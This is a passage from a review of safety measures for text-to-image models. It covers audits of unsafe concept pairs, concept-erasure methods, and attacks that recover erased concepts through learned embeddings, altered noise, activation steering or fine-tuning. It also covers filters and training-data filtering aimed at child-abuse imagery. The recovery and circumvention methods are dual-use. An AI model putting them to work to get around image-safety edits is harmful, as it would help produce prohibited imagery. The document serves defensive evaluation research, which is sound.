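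FLUX.1's extreme scores are partly a result of how the test prompts were chosen. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt only if FLUX.1 had drawn the right items from it, and annotators then discarded prompts whose FLUX.1 picture didn't have the intended safe or unsafe meaning. A model used to select prompts this way will almost inevitably draw the pair nearly every time and almost never avoid the unsafe meaning. The trend across the other models is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this effect.

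The conditional rates come from models that the researchers had not edited to avoid these pairs. The rates therefore show that better image generation doesn't automatically bring compositional safety, but they don't show what happens when a developer tries to exclude a pair.

Users can also create an unsafe pair by editing, such as by uploading a picture with one item and asking the model to add the other. The three models that support editing had high defense rates for edits, at 66% to 71%, again mostly because they often failed to show both items. When both items appeared, the models avoided the unsafe result 27% to 30% of the time, which is better than with text prompts alone but still poor.

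### Erasing the audit's pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tried nine ways of suppressing pairs in SDXL, using each method's default settings. They chose the ten pairs with the most prompts. The table shows six of the nine:

| Method | Unsafe picture from the erased pair | Both items drawn, other unsafe pairs | Both items drawn, harmless pairs | Single items drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 77.3% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 95.9% |
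| Negative prompt | 65.9% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| RECE | 67.6% | 67.0% | 80.6% | 86.5% |
| CoGFD | 62.4% | 74.5% | 89.6% | 95.4% |
| UCE | 61.4% | 70.2% | 89.1% | 93.1% |
| ESD | 60.1% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 93.3% |
| KSCU | 55.4% | 71.4% | 88.2% | 91.3% |

With KSCU, the most effective method, which concentrates on particular denoising steps, more than half of the prompts still produced an unsafe picture. With CoGFD, 62.4% did, so three or four attempts would usually be enough to produce one.

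The conditional defense rate is a poor measure of these edits because they are meant to stop the model from drawing both parts together, such as a child and a wine bottle. A fairer measure is the factor *m* from the earlier toy calculation, which is 1 if the parts succeed independently and close to zero after a successful edit. In SDXL, CoGFD lowered *m* only from about 0.88 to 0.76. Kim and colleagues' results on objects and styles correspond to an *m* of roughly 0.07.

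Zhang and colleagues describe a "severe" trade-off between safety and usefulness, which fits their results for RECE better than those for CoGFD. RECE damaged both single items and harmless pairs, and still left unsafe pictures in two thirds of cases. CoGFD seems to have removed little unsafe content and done little damage, since single items and harmless pairs came out almost as well as before.

After CoGFD, the model's success at drawing *other* unsafe pairs fell by 14 percentage points, while its success at drawing both items of the erased pair fell by only about 12. If these figures are right, the edit barely distinguished its target from unrelated combinations. The true drop for other pairs may be smaller, though, because the starting figure of 88.5% is oddly high given that the same unedited model drew both items for only 76.8% of all the unsafe prompts.

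It isn't clear why CoGFD did so much worse here than in its developers' tests. SDXL is a different model from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods were tuned for version 1.4. Settings tuned for SDXL might have helped. The pairs were also harder, and the results were judged differently. The audit's classifier correlated well with human judgments on data like its training data (0.83), but only moderately on combinations from HarmfulCmb that it had never seen (0.49). A careful developer could probably beat these erasure results, though nobody has shown by how much.

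### Filters and unfamiliar pairs

A filter only has to recognize a forbidden combination; it doesn't have to preserve the model's ability to draw the parts. Zhang and colleagues tested eight filters on unsafe pictures from FLUX.1 and measured each filter's recall, the share of those pictures it caught. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught none and a detector of sexual images caught 0.6%, as expected of filters that look for explicit content. The best filter that examined only the picture, Q16, caught 52.9%. A filter that read the prompt caught 83.1%, and combining it with Q16 raised recall to 92.1%.

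The published precision and accuracy imply that the combined filter also flagged about 35% of the safe items, nearly all because of the prompt filter. Q16 alone flagged about 1%. Rejecting a third of legitimate requests would make the combined filter impractical for providers.

Training a detector on the unsafe pairs helps it catch many more of them. One image detector, MultiHeaded, went from 21.5% recall to 90.6% on pairs it had seen in other pictures during training, and to 68.3% on pairs it had never seen. Another, PerspectiveVision, went from 24.7% to 84.9% on familiar pairs and 69.9% on unfamiliar ones. Both learned something general, since they caught roughly three times as many unfamiliar pairs as before, although Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure to generalize. MultiHeaded also raised many false alarms. Judging from its scores, about half of the pictures it flagged from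 unfamiliar pairs were safe.

More capable models can make this kind of judgment with less specific training. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on sets of pictures that are harmless one at a time but suggest something harmful together, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. OpenAI's moderation service caught 16% of the unsafe sets. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 caught 76% and wrongly flagged 6% of the safe sets, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% but wrongly flagged 33%.

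Lv and colleagues trained a much smaller model for this task. It caught 92% and wrongly flagged 10%. Its test sets came from the same process as its training sets, so the fairest comparison is with Zhang and colleagues' results on familiar pairs. The result still shows that a detector can learn to recognize harmful combinations without flagging everything that resembles them.

### Pairs that depend on social meaning

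Zhang and colleagues conclude that concept erasure is fundamentally unsuited to combinations, because the harm comes from the relation between harmless parts. They support this by showing that FLUX.1 attends to each item separately and doesn't appear to represent the unsafe meaning. CLIP also places pictures of a pair near or between pictures of its parts instead of in a group of their own, as one would expect of a model that composes by adding directions. But Kim and colleagues' results show that a developer can create a separate representation for a pair, at least with labeled examples, so its absence from an ordinary model isn't a fundamental barrier.

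The choice of pairs better explains much of the difficulty. Of the 51 pairs, 17 fall under hate speech or harassment, including an Asian person with a mathematical formula and a Black person with watermelon. The first could be a stereotype or a portrait of a mathematician, and the two pictures might be identical. As with phishing emails, no edit to the model could then allow one and exclude the other. The pairs in the sexual category mostly rely on innuendo, such as a banana with milk. Others, such as a meteor approaching Earth or a sandstorm over a city, are unsafe only under a very strict policy, so a filter that allows them isn't clearly wrong.

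*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) draws the boundary differently. For a test set of pictures containing written signs, annotators marked extremely subjective or culturally dependent cases as lacking inherent harm. The same rule would remove a large part of TwoHamsters.

If social meaning is the main difficulty, pairs with a visible boundary should be easier, and the results by category partly support this. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, models did worst on hate speech and harassment and better on regulated goods, the category that includes a child with a wine bottle. Lv and colleagues' detector also did well on regulated goods and on violence, where the evidence is a concrete object such as a weapon.

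The two studies had different results for sexual content. Zhang and colleagues found higher defense rates there, while Lv and colleagues' detector did relatively badly because suggestive pictures overlap with ordinary fashion and social scenes. Neither result provides much evidence about explicit imagery, whose boundary is easier to see.

Even when the difference between allowed and excluded pictures is visible, it can depend on more than which items appear. A picture of a boy next to his mother's beer contains both a child and alcohol, but it is harmless. The tests of CoGFD and competing methods covered each item alone or in other combinations, so they don't show whether an edited model can still draw harmless pictures that contain both.

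## Recovery tests: whether an erased concept is gone

An edited model that no longer paints like Van Gogh on request may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it in response to the usual words. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose users can find or create other ways to trigger the ability.

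The picture that appears instead doesn't show whether the concept is gone, because an ordinary model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. As Liu and Zhang (2025) formalize the problem in *Erased or Dormant?*, an erasure method aims to make p(*x* shows the concept | *c*) zero for every prompt *c* in some limited set. Even if it succeeds, the concept may still appear for prompts outside the set, or for the same prompts after a small change to the parameters.

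Researchers therefore try to make the model produce the concept again. Most attempts give the model some information about the concept, such as example pictures, so a success may partly come from that information. The best comparison is the same attempt on a model that never learned the concept. If the model with the erased concept learns to produce it much more easily, some of the ability must have survived.

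### Recovery through the inputs

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods, all they could find for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. Without changing the model's parameters, they searched for an artificial word (an embedding that belongs to no real word) that would make the model draw the erased concept. The search required access to the parameters and some example pictures.

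The artificial words recovered erased concepts from models edited with each of the seven methods. The unedited model drew ten kinds of object recognizably 77.9% of the time. ESD cut this to 0.2%, and the artificial words raised it again to 60.1%. They also raised the rate from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE and from 0.04% to 45.5% for concept ablation. These results refuted the ESD developers' claim that nobody could circumvent their method. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods were probably acting as input filters.

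They also ran the search on concepts a model had never learned. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training data, and separately tried concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's data. The search worked much worse for the missing concepts, so the artificial words were mostly drawing on an ability the model already had. However, the search did not restore every erased object. After erasure with FMN, it restored gas pumps in 80.4% of pictures but never restored churches or spaniels.

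Later defenses changed these results, at a price. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. One was gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept. Another, the task vector method, first trains the model to draw the concept more often and then applies the opposite change to the original parameters. Besides artificial words, the researchers used a partial picture, for which the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the concept:

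| Method | Erased, ordinary prompt | Erased, artificial word | Erased, partial picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

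With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look about equally good. The other tests reveal differences, and the methods that best resist recovery also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. The information in a partial picture can't fully explain why erased concepts reappear, because the model edited by gradient ascent started from the same kind of partial pictures and completed only 3.2% of them recognizably. Some of that resistance may come from general damage to the model.

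Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept. As gradient ascent and the task vector method were applied more strongly, the models tended to settle on one nearby alternative, while models erased with ESD produced varied pictures like those from an empty prompt. The researchers read settling on one alternative as a sign that the model had lost the ability to draw the concept. This is a weak sign because, as they acknowledge, a model that merely avoids a concept can also have a consistent replacement.

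An edited model that resists one kind of input often doesn't resist another. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover six concepts from models edited with nine methods. On models edited with AdvUnlearn, three attacks that altered the prompt succeeded in 2%, 3% and 26% of cases, but one that used a guiding picture succeeded in 62%, and one that changed the starting noise succeeded in 58%. Changing the starting noise recovered concepts from models edited with AEGIS in 97% of cases.

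Their own method, CeFlune, edits only the layers that respond most distinctively to the concept's name. It had the lowest average recovery rate, 24%, compared with 28% for STEREO, but changing the starting noise still recovered the concept 44% of the time. These rates are per prompt, and the researchers generated 30 pictures for each prompt in the starting-noise test. They derived the starting noise from reference pictures of the concept, and when they used random noise instead, success against ESD fell from 95% to 61%.

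Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that erased concepts can be recovered because most methods edit only the key and value matrices through which text enters the denoising network. These matrices hold just 2.2% of the network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3% in SDXL. Their method, AVCE, also edits the self-attention layers, which relate different parts of the picture to each other. After they erased several objects from SDXL, adversarial prompts recovered them 15% to 17% of the time with AVCE and 68% to 80% with STEREO.

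This comparison is weaker evidence about hidden abilities than it seems. The models edited with STEREO and AdvUnlearn still drew the objects about 70% of the time with ordinary prompts, so there was little hidden ability to recover. AVCE also uses signals from an audit during training and then scores well on that kind of audit. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one auditing protocol and three attacks.

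### Probing the network from inside

An auditor with access to both the original and the edited model can compare their activations. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, as in the earlier method for separating pairs. They train it only on the original model, then run both models on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, one with a cat and the other with a dog, for example, to find features that respond to "cat" in the original model but respond less after erasure.

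The researchers use the original model's average response on 30 such features as a fixed direction in activation space. They add this direction to the edited model's activations while it generates new scenes, then check the scenes for cats with a detector. They leave the prompt and the parameters unchanged. As a control, they put the same values on randomly chosen features.

The researchers planned 78 combinations of six erasure methods and 13 concepts, of which 67 were suitable for testing. A case counted as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. By this standard, the probe recovered 40 of the 67 cases, including 26 of 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The total of 40 is generous because the researchers used two rules for choosing which layers to probe and counted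 a case if either rule worked. Individually, the rules recovered 22 and 37 cases.

A success is also harder to interpret than with Pham and colleagues' artificial words. The added direction comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore claim only that the edited model still responds to the direction, and leave open how much of the concept it retained. Detectors also count fragments of the concept, such as cat fur without a cat.

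In the exploratory tests on cats erased with UCE, the probe succeeded 76% of the time. In a new test with the probe fixed in advance, it succeeded in only 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random features. In a separate sample, human raters accepted 10 of 20 probed pictures as cats in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 controls. In a small test on FLUX, the probe did barely better than random features, succeeding in 11 of 48 pictures compared with 8. These results are reasonable evidence that UCE left the model able to draw cats, but the evidence for most of the other cases is only suggestive.

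Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measures how hard it is to push a model back toward a concept. At each denoising step, the program adds a push *u*ₜ to the unfinished picture, and it searches for the cheapest series of pushes that makes the concept appear. In theory, if *P* is the probability that the model draws the concept without any push, then

lowest average cost of ½ Σ ‖*u*ₜ‖² Δ*t* = −log *P*

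where Δ*t* is the length of a step and the pushes must produce the concept every time. A rate of one in 21 million would correspond to a cost of about 17. If auditors could measure this cost accurately, they could estimate tiny probabilities without generating millions of pictures.

The estimates aren't nearly that accurate yet. The estimated cost for nudity was 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE. ESD's figure would imply a probability of about 10⁻³³, but the ESD model produced nudity in 9.8% of 1,500 pictures. Zhu therefore relies only on the rankings. In all 18 comparisons between two methods applied to the same concept, the method with the higher cost produced the concept less often.

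### Recovery through further training

Fine-tuning an edited model on pictures of the erased concept is the hardest test to interpret, because fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Liu and Zhang used light fine-tuning to restore concepts that ESD and UCE had erased, often with good visual quality. They note that users can restore what a developer erased with the same techniques they use to teach a model their own dog or a favorite style.

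Li and colleagues measured how quickly Van Gogh's style came back when they trained small add-ons on pictures in that style. After 100 training steps, the model edited with AdvUnlearn suppressed the style in 72.5% of pictures. Four other methods (ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune) suppressed it in 1.5% to 18.5%, and CeFlune in none, down from 99% before this training. CeFlune was therefore the easiest to reverse through training, although it had best resisted recovery through inputs. Its inventors say this reversibility could be useful if the reason for erasing a concept later disappears.

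The methods started from different points, since UCE had suppressed the style in only 43.5% of pictures before the training began. AdvUnlearn's result is probably due largely to the fact that it edits the text encoder, while the new training changed only the denoising network. The result therefore shows resistance to one kind of training rather than a lost ability. The experiment also did not test a model that had never learned Van Gogh's style, and such a model might have learned it quickly from the same pictures.

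Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures avoids this problem, because the model can't learn the erased concept from them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. With ESD, a classifier recognized the erased people in 14% of the model's pictures before fine-tuning and 95% after. The rate rose from 0% to 69% with EraseDiff, another method that retrains parameters, and from 4% to 39% with MACE. For three erased kinds of object, the rate rose from 19% to 99% with ESD but did not rise with MACE.

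This accidental return, which the researchers call concept resurgence, is the clearest evidence that these edits left much of the ability in place. Sometimes the erased content appeared when the prompt asked for something else, as when a request for an airplane produced an automobile, the erased concept. A company that fine-tunes a "safe" model on its own harmless pictures could therefore accidentally restore what the developer removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the developer or the company would then be responsible.

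In these tests, unrelated training hardly restored the concepts UCE had erased. Recognition rose from 0.1% to 0.4% for celebrities and from 2.3% to 3.0% for objects. But in Lu and colleagues' table, artificial words recover erased concepts more easily from UCE than from any other method. So if a concept doesn't return after unrelated training, that isn't evidence that the model has lost it.

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze a much simpler linear model. Erasure leaves the model with no response along certain directions, the erased subspace. Fine-tuning then changes the parameters along other directions, which may partly overlap with it. Let γ be the smallest overlap, meaning the smallest squared length that any fine-tuning direction of length 1 has within the erased subspace. The size of the push back into that subspace is then at least

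2 √(1 − α) · √γ

where 1 − α is the share of noise in the picture. The researchers conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, but the bound doesn't quite support this. If even one fine-tuning direction is perpendicular to the erased subspace, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The idea that related concepts share directions is still plausible, and it fits the observation that pictures of other celebrities bring erased ones back.

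### When suppression may be enough

Most of these tests require the model's parameters, and some also require the original model. People who can only send prompts to a closed service have neither, so a provider could reasonably argue that it doesn't matter if the ability survives in the network, as long as ordinary users can't reach it. Suriyakumar and colleagues still call concept unlearning a valuable tool.

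For such a service, the most relevant figure is how often prompts produce the content. Zhu generated 1,500 pictures per model from prompts that plainly asked for nudity. The unedited model produced it in 88.2% of pictures, Safe Latent Diffusion in 85.5%, UCE in 16.4%, ESD in 9.8% and RECE in 1.4%. The type of prompt matters a lot for some methods. Safe Latent Diffusion's rate was only 14.1% on a standard set of prompts that mostly don't ask for nudity outright. The rates also vary considerably with the choice of detector, though three detectors ranked the methods that edit parameters in the same order.

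At RECE's rate, a user has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 213 independent attempts. But a provider can add other safeguards. If a filter caught 99% of the remaining pictures, and its misses were unrelated to the model's, about one request in 7,000 would succeed, and the provider could close a user's account long before they had made that many. This may well be good enough for an excluded class where occasional failures are tolerable. That rate is still about 3,000 times the one in 21 million that Creţu and colleagues' standard would imply.

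Determined users of a closed service can also try unusual prompts. One attack in Li and colleagues' comparison, which doesn't require access to the erased model's parameters, succeeded in 23% of cases against UCE, 19% against ESD, 2% against AdvUnlearn and none against CeFlune. On SDXL, however, Deng and colleagues found that the same attack recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn 66% of the time. The reply is also weaker if the service accepts uploaded pictures or sells fine-tuning, since either gives users another way to try to recover the concept.

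### When an attempt to recover a concept fails

A failed recovery attempt shows that one method, with a certain amount of effort, did not bring the concept back, but other methods may still work. In Shi and colleagues' audit, the sparse autoencoder probe did not recover Van Gogh's style from any of the three edited models it could test. A cruder probe, which added the average difference in activations without selecting features, did bring back his brushwork. Lu and colleagues found cases where two different searches for an input failed to bring back an erased concept, church, but adding extra random noise during generation succeeded. Zhu found models that scored well on the cost measure but still produced the concept when given a prompt found by search.

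Failed attempts to recover a concept are more informative when the attempts are varied and the auditor has shown that they work on other models. Some of the best evidence that a model has lost a concept comes from erasure by gradient ascent. Artificial words, partial pictures and extra noise each usually failed to recover concepts erased this way, but succeeded against other erasure methods. However, extra noise occasionally worked, and the edited model had lost much of its skill at unrelated things. To support a strong claim of removal, an auditor would also need to show that restoring the concept takes about as much data and training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

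## Image models trained on filtered data

Data filtering aims to keep a concept out of a model's training so that the developer has nothing to erase afterward, but it costs far more than editing a trained model. When the excluded class is a combination of concepts, the developer must also decide which pictures to remove.

### Why removing the illegal pictures is not enough

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is the best-known set of child safety guidelines in this area. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, wrote it with the group All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. It recommends that developers find, remove and report abuse material in their data, and that they also keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Otherwise, a model could learn about children and adult sexual content from separate,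 lawful pictures and combine the two, which is called compositional generalization.

Thorn expects the second measure to have a "significant" impact, the higher of its two ratings. The evidence it lists is thin: two papers on synthetic data, including Okawa and colleagues' study of colored shapes. Thorn acknowledges that it is unclear when and how models combine concepts. The measure applies to models that anyone can download, and Thorn asks only for "best efforts". Polgar (2024) announced in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* that ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, had committed to the broader principles.

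The same reasoning leads to a lawful way to test a model. Trying to generate the illegal combination may be a crime, so Thorn suggests checking separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce images of children. If it does both well and is generally good at combining concepts, it can probably combine these two.

A developer who follows the recommendation has to give up one of the two parts. Developers had tried versions of both options before Thorn published its guidelines.

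### A model without people, and one without explicit images

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, tried to remove all pictures of people from their training data. They started with several hundred million pictures and tuned a classifier to miss fewer than 1% of those that showed people. A check on another 1,024 pictures found no misses, though a check of that size could still have missed a rate of about 300,000 pictures in every 100 million. They then tried to make the trained model draw people, and never got a recognizable human.

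This is the most successful exclusion by filtering in this section. It was easier because the model was small, with 300 million parameters compared with 3.5 billion for the main GLIDE model, and because the filter removed a whole class whose boundary is much clearer than an age threshold.

Besides being unable to draw people, the filtered model was much worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, than an equally small model trained on the full data. It also drew simple symbols less faithfully, including the recycling symbol, which the filter hadn't targeted. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset caused these problems.

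They also found that other components can restore some of what a filter removes. When they used an unfiltered version of CLIP to steer the filtered model, some recognizable facial expressions appeared. This added little to what users could already do, since the same version of CLIP did about as well with another public image model. But it is a reason to be careful about calling a system "filtered" when only one of its components was trained on filtered data.

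Stability AI used an automated filter to remove adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to choose between pictures of children and pornographic pictures. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users then found it harder to generate people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) describes how the company loosened the filter within weeks and trained the model further on the larger dataset.

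The Decoder reported that Mostaque also answered critics by noting that users could fine-tune the model on adult content themselves. This is true, but users with worse intentions can also fine-tune it, which weakens the safety argument for filtering.

The filter had some effect. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,334 prompts that were likely to produce unsafe images, mostly sexual ones, and generated ten pictures from each. A safety classifier flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, which had no such filter, and 14.4% of those from version 2.1. Someone drawing prompts at random from this set would need 13 attempts with version 1.5 for a 95% chance of at least one unsafe picture, and 20 with version 2.1. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images when the prompt was explicit but still drew nudes for some prompts about art. The two versions also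 use different text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

### What a child detector misses

Creţu and colleagues ran the missing controlled experiment. They removed only images of children from the training data, since removing all people seemed too drastic. They considered "children" a narrower concept than sexually explicit conduct and easier to define. They counted any depiction of a person under 18 as an image of a child, including drawings and pictures that show only part of the body.

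The researchers first tested more than 20 ways of automatically finding pictures with children in them. On a sample of about 10,000 pictures of people, the best method that used only captions found 58.8% of the pictures with children, and the best that used only the image found 87.9%. Combining an image model with a long list of words for children found 93.9%, but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

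Creţu and colleagues used this combined detector on two public datasets. CC3M has 2.3 million pictures of all kinds with carefully cleaned captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million pictures with human faces and much messier captions. A different detector would have caught 92.4% of the child pictures in LAION-Face, but running it would have cost about $23,400 and taken 32 years if it processed one picture at a time. The combined detector caught 87.3%.

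The filter removed about 27% of the pictures in each dataset. The researchers' estimates imply that roughly three quarters of the pictures removed from CC3M, and three fifths of those removed from LAION-Face, showed no child. About 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

Whether that is too many depends on how many examples a model needs. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated this for individual people and art styles by comparing how often each one appeared in Stable Diffusion's training data with how well the model imitated it. Recognizable imitation began at between 200 and 600 pictures, in datasets of 2.3 billion or more. The toy experiments left open whether a concept's share of the data or its absolute number of examples matters. A few hundred pictures is a negligible share of 2.3 billion, so the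 absolute number seems to matter more for people and styles.

If children made up 7% of a dataset that size, as they do in CC3M, a detector that catches 93.9% of the pictures of them would leave almost 10 million. To leave only 600, it would have to miss fewer than four in every million of those pictures. These figures are only a rough guide, because Verma and colleagues didn't train new models to confirm their threshold, and "child" is a far broader concept than one painter's style. The pictures that a detector misses may also be the least informative ones, such as those with a child far in the background. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures a model learns to draw children from, so that detectors can focus on those.

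### Training with and without the pictures

For each dataset, Creţu and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another on the data that remained after filtering. Both models in each pair started from the same parameters and received their data in the same order, as far as the filter allowed, so any large difference between them should come from the filtering. As is usual, the researchers trained only the denoising network from scratch.

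The researchers tested a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses, because it would be illegal and unethical to test the combination that the recommendation is meant to prevent. They chose glasses because these also change a person's appearance and can affect whether a viewer perceives the person as a child. Human raters judged the pictures on a seven-point scale, from very confident that there was no child with glasses to very confident that there was. An attempt succeeded if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child with glasses.

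| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Child pictures the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child pictures as a share of the remaining data | about 0.6% | about 2% |
| Attempts for a 95% chance, prompts written by hand | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance, prompts found by automated search | 9 | 7 |
| Average perceived age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average perceived age, filtered model, prompts written by hand | 15.0 | 15.4 |

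By the repeated-attempts formula, 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23%. At ten seconds a picture, they take two minutes. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtering adds up to about ten attempts, so the unfiltered model must have needed only two or three. This implies that filtering reduced the success rate of a single attempt by roughly two thirds to three quarters, which is a real reduction but falls far short of the researchers' own standard.

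The effect on age is more striking. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, the researchers estimate that filtering made the people in successful pictures look seven to eight years older with handwritten prompts and about six and a half years older with automated search. Many of the successes must therefore show adolescents. The law protects adolescents too, so these pictures rightly count as failures of the filter. But getting a clearly younger child with glasses would presumably take more attempts, and the table doesn't show how many.

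Modest further training removed most of this protection. The filtered model then needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one on LAION-Face, and one more on CC3M. The age gap shrank to about three years. Filtering also made no measurable difference to a technique that teaches a model what a particular person looks like, although only five people rated those pictures.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data offers limited protection for closed-weight models and none for open-weight ones. The conclusion about open-weight models is slightly too strong, since some of the age gap remained and not every user will retrain a model. The result still weakens the case for Thorn's recommendation, which is addressed to developers of open models. The recommendation makes more sense for closed models, because their users usually can't retrain them.

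### If the filter were perfect

A better detector might remove every picture of a child from the training data. Nobody has such a detector, so Creţu and colleagues looked for a concept that could not have been in a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cartoon cat from the Pokémon series. The character first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained, so it was absent from the training data of both the model and its text encoder, as it would be after perfect filtering.

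Prompting failed completely. Neither the character's name nor 20 different descriptions of it, each tried five times, produced a single picture of Sprigatito. This is a useful counterexample to the argument in *UnUnlearning* that a user can restore a removed concept by describing it, as with the tiger. A description gives an image model the parts, but evidently not the exact arrangement that makes a character recognizable. (A hundred failures show only that the success rate for such descriptions is below about 3%.)

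After the researchers fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. Because the name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", they repeated the test with the letters scrambled. The model learned the character but could not reliably add glasses until they fine-tuned the text encoder as well, which raised the success rate to 85%. The text encoder therefore seems to matter both for recognizing a new concept's name and for combining the concept with old ones.

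Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, found much the same with painting. They trained an image model on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. Their text encoder had learned only from text, so no part of the model had learned from paintings. In a sample of 10,000 pictures that passed the filter, 71 still contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but none contained a painting.

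The researchers then trained small add-ons on 9 to 50 works by each of 17 artists. When the model generated new pictures in an artist's style, 76% of raters thought it matched the style better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did when prompted with the artist's name. At restyling existing pictures, raters judged the model about as good as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of add-on. Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data included more than 191 million pictures with art in them.

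Most of the recovery tests on erased concepts lacked this comparison. A model trained on almost no art acquired a style about as well as one trained on millions of artworks. So even a nearly perfect filter adds little tamper resistance for styles, and quick relearning is weak evidence that an edited model had retained the style.

The filter still limited users who didn't retrain the model. A technique that copies the style of an example picture without any training had a style score of 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.22 on the model trained on photographs. As with Sprigatito, a model trained on clean data largely failed to produce the concept until someone trained it on examples.

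Neither experiment shows what would happen with children. Both new concepts were probably easy to learn, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 knew cats, cartoons and other Pokémon, and photographs contain much of the color and texture that a painting style rearranges. A child shares most features with an adult, which suggests that a model trained on pictures of adults would also learn quickly. That similarity might even make prompting more successful than it was for Sprigatito, because the boundary between adolescents and adults is gradual and a model could cross it without having seen a minor.

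### Effects on playgrounds and mothers

A filter that removes pictures of children also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues first looked for damage with a standard measure of image quality on four sets of pictures. Filtering did little damage by this measure, with a significant change in only two cases. But the measure averages over many subjects and can hide damage to a few, so they also tested three concepts that often appear alongside children.

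Filtering made the model trained on LAION-Face worse at drawing playgrounds, but not the one trained on CC3M. This is probably because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most faces in a playground belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds. In CC3M, 58% of the pictures have no people in them, so plenty of empty playgrounds probably remained.

Filtering did not make "woman" harder to draw, and it made "mother" easier in some cases, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers were simpler. But both filtered models drew mothers who looked older, and the filtered LAION-Face model also drew more of its women and mothers as paintings or other stylized images instead of photographs. Mothers without babies are an expected result of removing children, but the change in age is an unintended side effect. A developer who tested only whether the model could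 still draw a mother would not notice it.

Some of these effects might come from the many pictures that the detector removed by mistake. To check, the researchers trained two more models with filters that removed fewer pictures by mistake but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked older and the women no longer looked more stylized. On CC3M, however, the new filter made playgrounds harder for the model to draw and mothers more stylized, which the first filter had not done. Creţu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of filter have unintended consequences. The comparison used only 50 pictures per concept from each model, so some of these differences may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

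A larger dataset would probably improve the model's pictures of playgrounds, because enough photos of empty ones would remain after filtering. Its pictures of mothers might still include too few young women. If young mothers appear with their children more often than older mothers do, the filter will remove a larger share of their photos from a dataset of any size.

### How far the results carry over

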